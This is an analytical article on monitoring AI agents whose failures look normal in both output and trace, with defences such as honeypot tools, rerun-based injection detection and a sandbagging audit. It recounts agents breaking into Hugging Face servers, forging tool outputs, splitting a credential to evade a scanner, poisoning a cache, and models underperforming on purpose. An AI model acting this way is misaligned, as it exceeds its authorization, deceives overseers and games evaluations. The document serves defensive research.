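| An agent disguised a credential to get past a security scanner while looking for other systems' solutions. | A correct solution, if the agent had found and submitted one | Steps that looked acceptable one by one, and an open statement of their purpose | OpenAI, during monitored internal use | Not reported |

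A check of the task's result alone would not have exposed any of these failures. The traces contained plain evidence of all five.

Quick discovery doesn't always undo the harm. OpenAI soon withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants in the public benchmark had already seen the method and used it to build record-breaking entries.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a program. An agent proves that it has succeeded by submitting a flag, a secret string stored on the system under attack. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the weakness named in the task. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated environments) without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal server called Artifactory.

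On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders on this server and that other agents could read the folder names. It asked for help in a folder name. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could compute the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers because it didn't read transcripts. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag, so they set out to fool a trace check.

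Some agents hoped to use records of other runs, stored on Hugging Face, to learn how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found leaked user credentials. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return its own secret keys, and by the afternoon another agent was running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI found that they had downloaded four private code repositories and run code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets.

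A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have found plenty of evidence that they were acting outside their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged going outside the task. They found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the task.

Hugging Face had only its own logs, which made the agents' behaviour look milder than their reasoning did. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models might not even have regarded their behaviour as cheating. It cited Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account and described an agent cautiously mapping out what it could do. The agents' actions were consistent with both cheating and cautious exploration, but their reasoning showed that many of them knew they had no permission.

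The agents' reasoning also changed the account of their motive. OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labeled about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' runs. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and many agents had both motives.

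### Warnings that OpenAI had before the attack

OpenAI had seen related behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | OpenAI's report describes none. |
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the run could continue. |
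| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on July 7. |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual requests linked to Artifactory's access rights. | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June and July alerts came from tools that watch networks and servers. OpenAI's reasoning monitors mostly covered internal coding, so the traces in which agents planned the attack went unread at the time.

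Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

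The alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own incident. While investigating that incident, it had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing records.

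OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, but OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. In June, staff knew about the message board and let the agents continue. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

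### A credential split into two pieces

In the case of the disguised credential, by contrast, a check was running, but the agent eventually got past it. While working on a problem, the agent noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions. These were private, but the agent tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised an authentication token, a string that works like a password.

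The agent then split the token into two pieces, disguised both, and wrote code that rejoined them when it ran. The whole token never appeared in one place, so the scanner had nothing to match. The agent said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI uses the case to show that a sequence of steps can look unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The scanner checked only one piece of text at a time, and each piece looked normal. The problem was visible in the full trace, which contained the blocked attempt, the workaround and the reason for it. A monitor with access to the whole sequence could have caught this without any information about the particular disguise.

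This problem differs from the one at Hugging Face, where no monitor was reading the relevant traces. More staff or wider monitoring would address that gap, but a scanner that examines strings in isolation would miss a split token no matter how many runs it covered. In neither case did both the output and the trace look normal.

### What routine monitoring has caught and missed

After these failures, OpenAI paused internal use of the long-running model and built a monitor that follows the whole run. If the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity.

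The examples make that judgement questionable. In one miss, the agent tried to log in to other employees' computing environments without a good reason, and failed. In another, it tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill in its environment, but the command timed out. Little harm followed, but a monitor that misses an attempt because the attempt failed may also miss a later one that succeeds. The replays were also inexact, because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour.

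OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions the monitor reads, how many it pauses or how many of those pauses are false alarms, so we can't estimate the monitor's recall or precision. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that staff have since tuned it to interrupt users less often, which suggests that false alarms were a nuisance.

On July 20, OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it had restored access several weeks earlier. That same day, it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The report and the evidence are consistent because the monitored sessions and the ExploitGym runs were separate uses of OpenAI's models. But a clean record in one monitored system is weak evidence about related systems.

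OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. It has also searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour. It found that cheating and unauthorised probing of infrastructure had increased during the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack. It also found the case of the copied software library in this search. Training had rewarded the agent for that break-in because its output was correct.

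Reading traces on this scale is expensive and unreliable. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, on some 1,300 transcripts and the message board. That is roughly $300 per transcript, but they went through many of them several times, and a routine monitor would normally read each run once. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them.

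Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The team found no case of Sol misleading them on purpose, but they couldn't rule it out.

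Task results could help a company decide which traces to read first. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A monitor with a limited budget could start with runs on tasks that no model has solved, and a sudden pass on one would be a good reason to read that run's trace closely.

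### Agents that altered their own traces

At Hugging Face, the trace was good evidence because it mostly recorded what the agents had done. The agents were trying to change that by submitting a computed flag with a transcript that seemed to show an honest solution.

Some agents broke out of their containers, the isolated spaces where their commands ran, and replaced part of the system that executed tool calls. They could then appear to run one command while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such forgery in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Their automated search missed some cases, including forgery by the agent that started the main message board.

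All the forgeries the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents also had to set up the trick before using it, and those steps remained in the transcript. Some agents also aimed to erase earlier evidence, but the investigators found no case in which they had succeeded by July 13. The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, which often described the plan openly.

OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. But Wijk and colleagues say the forged outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may be describing different logs or different runs, but neither explains the discrepancy. A company that relies on trace checks needs to know whether agents can alter the log its monitor reads.

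Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently thorough forgery might be undetectable from the transcript. They doubt that one occurred, because they would have expected to also find cases that fell between the crude tests and a perfect forgery in severity. That inference is reasonable for agents that developed their methods together on a message board, but the lack of intermediate cases would be weaker evidence about an attacker who had perfected a method elsewhere.

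### How a swapped target could have fooled both checks

Another of the agents' plans came closer to a failure that looks normal in both the output and the trace. Many of their tasks were impossible because the weakness named in the task could not be used to get the flag. The agents built altered versions of the target programs in which the weakness did work, and placed them in Artifactory's cache, where the server stores copies of software to distribute. The plan was for the testing system to load an altered program instead of the original.

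OpenAI confirmed that agents had stored an image (a packaged copy of a program and its environment) under the name of a trusted image. It found no evidence that any run had loaded the substitute, and Wijk and colleagues didn't see the agents achieve this either.

If they had, an agent that had never seen the message board could have received one of the altered programs, exploited the named weakness as instructed, and submitted the correct flag. The output check would have passed, and the trace would have shown an honest solution. But the score would have been wrong, because the program was no longer the one in the benchmark. Similarly, the refund agent can correctly pay a claim based on a purchase date that someone else has altered.

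The evidence would be in the server's cache and in the traces of the agents that made the swap, but not in the run under review.

### Why known incidents can't show how common doubly normal failures are

The table has a selection effect because it includes only incidents that left a sign somewhere. Suppose a company's agents have 40 detectable failures in a year, and it discovers 30 of them. Its list will contain 30 incidents whether the agents also had zero or a thousand failures that looked normal in both the output and the trace, so the length of the list is not evidence of how many such failures occurred.

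The same effect skews the set of known cases. OpenAI found much of the earlier misbehaviour by searching the models' reasoning, so its collection would under-represent agents that cheated with little or no written reasoning, as newer models might. Failures that cause obvious disruption are also easier to find. The June takeover came fully to light because the agents sent so much traffic to the server that it stopped working.

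Wijk and colleagues' dataset also has this limitation. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for the address of the main message board, and the rest by searching for other signs of the intrusion. The team estimates that its dataset includes the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That estimate doesn't cover agents that misbehaved without using the board or leaving any of the other signs.

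Times to discovery are also biased. The reported delays in the table range from about a day to nine days, but an average of known delays leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, some of which may already be months old.

All five cases come from OpenAI, whose unusually detailed reports make them easier to compare. They don't show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than others. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has disclosed similar cases of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat.

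METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. This would give a better count of the failures people notice and make companies easier to compare. Failures where both the output and the trace look normal would still go uncounted, because someone has to recognise an incident before they can log it.

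## Tests that intervene instead of only watching

When a faulty run produces the same output and trace as a sound one, a tester can still change the situation and run the agent again. A faulty agent may then behave differently from a sound one.

An intervention helps only if it changes something the fault depends on. Suppose a refund agent pays correctly whenever the order records carry a test label, but otherwise overpays a friend's account in 30% of runs. More runs with the label won't expose the fault, but ten runs without the label have a 97% chance of including at least one overpayment. If the agent instead overpays only when a particular year appears in the prompt, removing the label won't help.

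The table matches interventions to the four reasons why a failure can look normal in both views.

| Why the failure looks normal | What the tester changes | What may then differ | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is dormant during the test | Details of the test set-up, or the model itself through further training | The agent's behaviour or its score | A trigger that nobody thought to vary |
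| Every step is permitted | Adds a fake tool, or reruns a step with the request or the retrieved text altered | The agent calls the fake tool, or its next call depends on the wrong source | An attack that supplies only a false fact |
| The record omits the act | Plants a fake credential | The credential raises an alarm wherever someone uses it | Acts that never touch the credential |
| The harm shows only across many runs | Reruns the same case with one private fact altered | The reply changes with the fact | Leaks of facts that nobody varied |

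None of the studies below reruns a case with a private fact altered.

### Fake tools and fake credentials

Security teams have long used honeypots, which are fake servers, files or passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) applies the idea to agents by adding three fake tools to an agent's tool list. The tools have names such as "export_all_user_data" and only return an error. A refund agent has no reason to call one, but an agent hijacked by a note in an order record might.

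AgentShield also plants five fake credentials and raises an alarm if one appears in a tool call. Its third layer, an allowlist, flags any payment, email or web address outside an approved set. The allowlist is passive because it doesn't change the agent's situation.

A fake credential can reveal an act that the trace leaves out. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that a stolen fake credential can raise an alarm when the thief uses it, even if nobody noticed the theft. In AgentShield's standard tests, the agents didn't browse the files that held the fake credentials, so the credentials never raised an alarm. Fake credentials did catch some attacks written to steal credentials.

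Rassul and Rashid tested four models on AgentDojo, with 512 attacked runs each. The attacks were in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mix of English and Kurdish.

| Model | Attacked runs flagged | Alarms from fake tools | Alarms from the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

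Few runs were flagged, mainly because the agents ignored most attacks. But the allowlist raised most of the alarms on every model, so these results are better evidence for a passive rule than for traps. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare traps with a control that has the same protections but no traps, and Rassul and Rashid don't report one either.

The paper reports that AgentShield caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. The second figure is hard to interpret because the paper elsewhere reports no successful attacks in 512 undefended runs of GPT-5-mini.

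Traps should be best at avoiding false alarms. They raised none in 485 normal runs, with a 95% interval extending to 0.79%. Even at that rate, about 70% of flags would be real if 2% of runs were hijacked and the traps caught 91% of them. However, the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times on GPT-4o-mini alone, so the true uncertainty is larger. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims 100% precision for its own fake tools, but it bases this on the argument that no benign request leads to them, without measuring it. A confused agent that tries every tool on its list could still call one.

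### What "zero evasions" rests on

Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks to get past AgentShield and ran each one three times in each of three languages. In some attacks, the attacker knew only that a defence existed, while in others the attacker knew the fake tools' names or all three layers.

| Model | Runs | Successful attacks | Caught | Missed | Calls to fake tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
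| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | None to catch | None to miss | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 16 |

They summarise this as zero evasions on commercial models. But no attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini, so the claim rests on 43 attacks against GPT-4o-mini.

If a check misses a share p of successful attacks, the chance that it catches 43 in a row is (1 − p)^43. This falls to 5% when p is 6.7%, so catching all 43 is still compatible with a miss rate of almost 7%. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/n after n trials with no misses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 43 trials, that gives 7.0%.

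This calculation assumes independent trials, but the 43 successes include repeats and translations of the same attacks. If they were equivalent to only 15 independent trials, the upper bound would be 18%.

With the same model, AgentShield missed 12 of the 129 successful attacks in the ordinary test, or 9.3%. At that rate, it would have only about a 1.5% chance of catching 43 in a row, so the attacks written to evade it were apparently easier to catch than the ordinary ones. One of the published examples may help explain why. It tells the agent to run "export_all_user_data", a fake tool that an attacker trying to avoid the traps would not use.

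The fake tools caught at most 15 of the 43 attacks, because GPT-4o-mini called them only 15 times in the whole test. The allowlist or the fake credentials caught the rest, at least 28. The seven misses on the open models came from gaps in the allowlist, which Rassul and Rashid consider fixable.

### When an agent recognises the trap

Some of the attacks warned the agent that a tool was a trap. Rassul and Rashid write that agents called the fake tools 87 times despite the warning, but that total covers all 48 attacks in the table above, including any that told the agent to use a fake tool, so it doesn't measure how agents respond to a warning.

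Other evidence suggests that AI systems can learn to recognise traps. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attacker that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues, and in 19% without them. Better disguises make traps harder to detect. In tests reported in *PHANTOM*, scanner models would have flagged 39.1% of fake credentials made from templates, compared with 13% of those tailored to the organisation.

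A fake tool in an agent's list is harder to disguise. Rassul and Rashid gave their fake tools obviously malicious names so that an uncompromised agent would never call one by accident. More hijacked agents might call a tool with a more believable name, but uncompromised agents would call it too, so a call would no longer be strong evidence of a hijack.

### Rerunning a step without the user's request

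A trap detects nothing if the hijacked agent uses only real tools. Suppose the refund agent is about to send an email. The instruction may have come from the user or from a note in the order record. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading the trace doesn't show which source the action depends on. To find out, the tester has to remove one source and see whether the agent still proposes the email.

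Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's request. Their test works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call, and the system holds it back.
2. The system gives the same model everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it.
3. It compares the tool calls proposed in the two runs. It also keeps calls from earlier reruns, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before turning to the attacker's.
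4. If two calls are similar enough, it stops the agent.

In a normal run, nothing prompts the model to issue a €108 refund once the request is removed, so the calls don't match. If a planted note contains an instruction to email a customer's address to a stranger, the model proposes the same email with or without the request, and the match triggers the alarm.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four attack types from 16.06% to 0.24%. It raised false alarms on 9 of the 97 normal tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks rather than errors. That is a reasonable point, but MELON would block the agent even if the user had written the to-do list.

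Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 48 worked through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect these. In another ten, the agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted during the original run and made fewer calls than in the rerun, so the calls didn't match.

### Changing the retrieved content instead

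*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request and weakens anything in the retrieved text that might steer the agent. A language model rewrites commands as descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. If the agent no longer proposes the same tool call, the original text probably prompted it. The system uses the rewritten text only for this comparison, because rewriting can lose details the agent needs for its task.

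The rerun has to remove every copy of the planted instruction. *CausalArmor* (2026), which describes a related defence, notes that an agent may already have repeated the instruction in its own reasoning. If that reasoning stays in the context, the agent may propose the harmful call again even after the system has cleaned the source.

Zhang and colleagues vary the request and the retrieved content separately. When their system, AgentSentry, detects that planted text is causing an action, it removes that text and lets the agent continue. They compared it with the other methods on AgentDojo, using three models and three types of attack. The ranges below cover the three models.

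| Method | False alarms on normal tasks | Successful attacks | Attacked runs that still completed the user's task safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 26–39% | 40–58% |
| MELON | 14–24% | 1–2% | 28–41% |
| CausalArmor | 45–66% | 12–13% | 48–56% |
| AttriGuard | 21–26% | 2–7% | 68–75% |
| AgentSentry | 2–5% | 0% | 72–82% |

These false-alarm rates for MELON are higher than the 9.28% that Zhu and colleagues reported, and on GPT-4o the rate was 23.71%. Zhang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system on a newer version of the benchmark, so neither figure reliably predicts what another company would get.

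Their result of zero, like Rassul and Rashid's, needs an interval, and they report one. For each model, no attack succeeded in 949 attempts, so the 95% interval for the success rate extends up to 0.39%. They also made harder tests with longer tasks, in which the planted text had to survive many steps before it took effect, and 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

False alarms still matter at these rates. If 2% of runs were hijacked and AgentSentry caught all of them, a 4% false-alarm rate would mean only about a third of its interventions were justified. Its false alarms would do less damage than MELON's, because AgentSentry usually lets the work continue.

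Reruns also take time and money. MELON and AttriGuard roughly double the cost of running an agent. AgentSentry increased the average time for a normal task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. It would be worse if a rerun repeated a real action, such as issuing a second refund, so Zhang and colleagues reuse the tools' earlier results and never execute the calls that a rerun proposes.

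### What malware analysis teaches about dormant faults

An agent with a dormant fault may pass all these tests. Security researchers face this problem with malicious software that looks for signs that it is running in a laboratory. If it finds any, it crashes, stalls or imitates a harmless program, and it attacks only on a real victim's computer. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers of AI agents should expect the same problem, whether or not an agent intends to deceive. Anything an agent can observe about the test is part of its input, so it can change what the agent does.

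One recommended test is to run the same tasks in several versions of the test environment, with different tool interfaces, logging and response times, and report the worst result. This would probably have exposed the small model that Santos-Grueiro trained to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. Reporting the worst result can also make a sound agent look bad, because an agent that passes each version 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten. The tester therefore needs to repeat a failed version before drawing conclusions.

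Aonzo and colleagues also suggest shadow executions, in which the agent uses realistic services that block irreversible actions. They advise testers to retest agents at unpredictable times after release, and to treat an agent's repeated checks of the system or its timing as a warning sign. Such checks are not proof, though, because a coding agent may have good reasons to inspect the computer it runs on.

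The article draws on decades of experience with malware but doesn't test these measures on agents. That experience is also only partly encouraging, because as analysts made their laboratories more realistic, malware authors found subtler ways to recognise them, and this contest continues. A program that behaves the same way in the laboratory and on a real computer may still be hiding something.

### An audit of models that underperformed on purpose

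In sandbagging, another kind of dormant fault, the model withholds an ability instead of a harmful act. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by AISI that tested how well auditors can detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models without training any of the five, and then another 80 with training allowed.

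| Kind of test | Results on the two underperforming models | Results on sound models |
|---|---|---|
| From outside: reading transcripts and changing the prompt | Raised suspicion of one and missed the other | Raised suspicion of all three |
| Of model internals: probes for deception | Gave a strong signal on one and nothing usable on the other | Sometimes reacted to harmless habits of writing |
| Further training on one correct example | Restored full performance in both, though the team didn't try it on one model's crucial task in time | Also raised some scores by 10 points or more |

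In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three sound models was underperforming, and named one of the actual underperformers, Cedar, as the only model fit for release.

Changing the prompt misled the testers, who expected a large gain in score to reveal withheld ability. Models that weren't withholding ability also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. An intervention is informative only if the tester knows how a model without the problem being tested for responds to it.

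The probes were more promising. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, here to separate honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them. The auditors discarded the probe for Oak, the second underperformer, after it failed validation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which probes had similar problems, varying between models and generalising poorly across types of deception.

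In the second phase, the auditors trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests, and the auditors identified it. They also cleared one of the sound models. But they wrongly cleared Oak, which underperformed on security exercises, because they ran out of time before training it on those exercises and training on other tasks had no effect there. Their final score was two out of five.

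Later analysis showed that the right training would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 points. Oak had been withholding only 13 points, so the rest was ordinary learning. Sound models can also learn from an example, and one such model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. A gain after training is weak evidence of sandbagging unless it is much larger than a sound model's gain would be.

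An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it underperformed deliberately, because training removes the underperformance either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend training for this purpose. It requires correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended research. A model that underperforms because of its own reasoning might also resist training better than these models, which other people had trained to underperform. The exercise included only five models and one team of auditors, so it can't give reliable error rates for any of the methods.

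### Attacks that use permitted tools in expected ways

Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attacker who stays within approved tools, recipients and values gets past every layer of AgentShield. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap when they adapted attacks to their own system, AgentSentry. It stopped 17 of the 19 attacks that worked on an undefended agent. The other two planted a false recipient as an ordinary-looking fact, with no instruction for the system to find.

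These tests also miss the fraudster's altered purchase date. The refund agent has no reason to call a fake tool, because it is doing its job. Rerunning it without the order record would stop the refund, but that would also happen if the record were honest, since a refund should depend on the purchase date. Varying the test environment or training the model wouldn't help either, because the agent has no dormant fault and isn't withholding anything.

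An independent record could still expose the false date. So could a second party who can check the state, like the simulated telecom customers in Advani's runs. The shop could test for such a safeguard by altering some dates itself and counting how many refunds go through, but that would measure only how well it catches this one trick.
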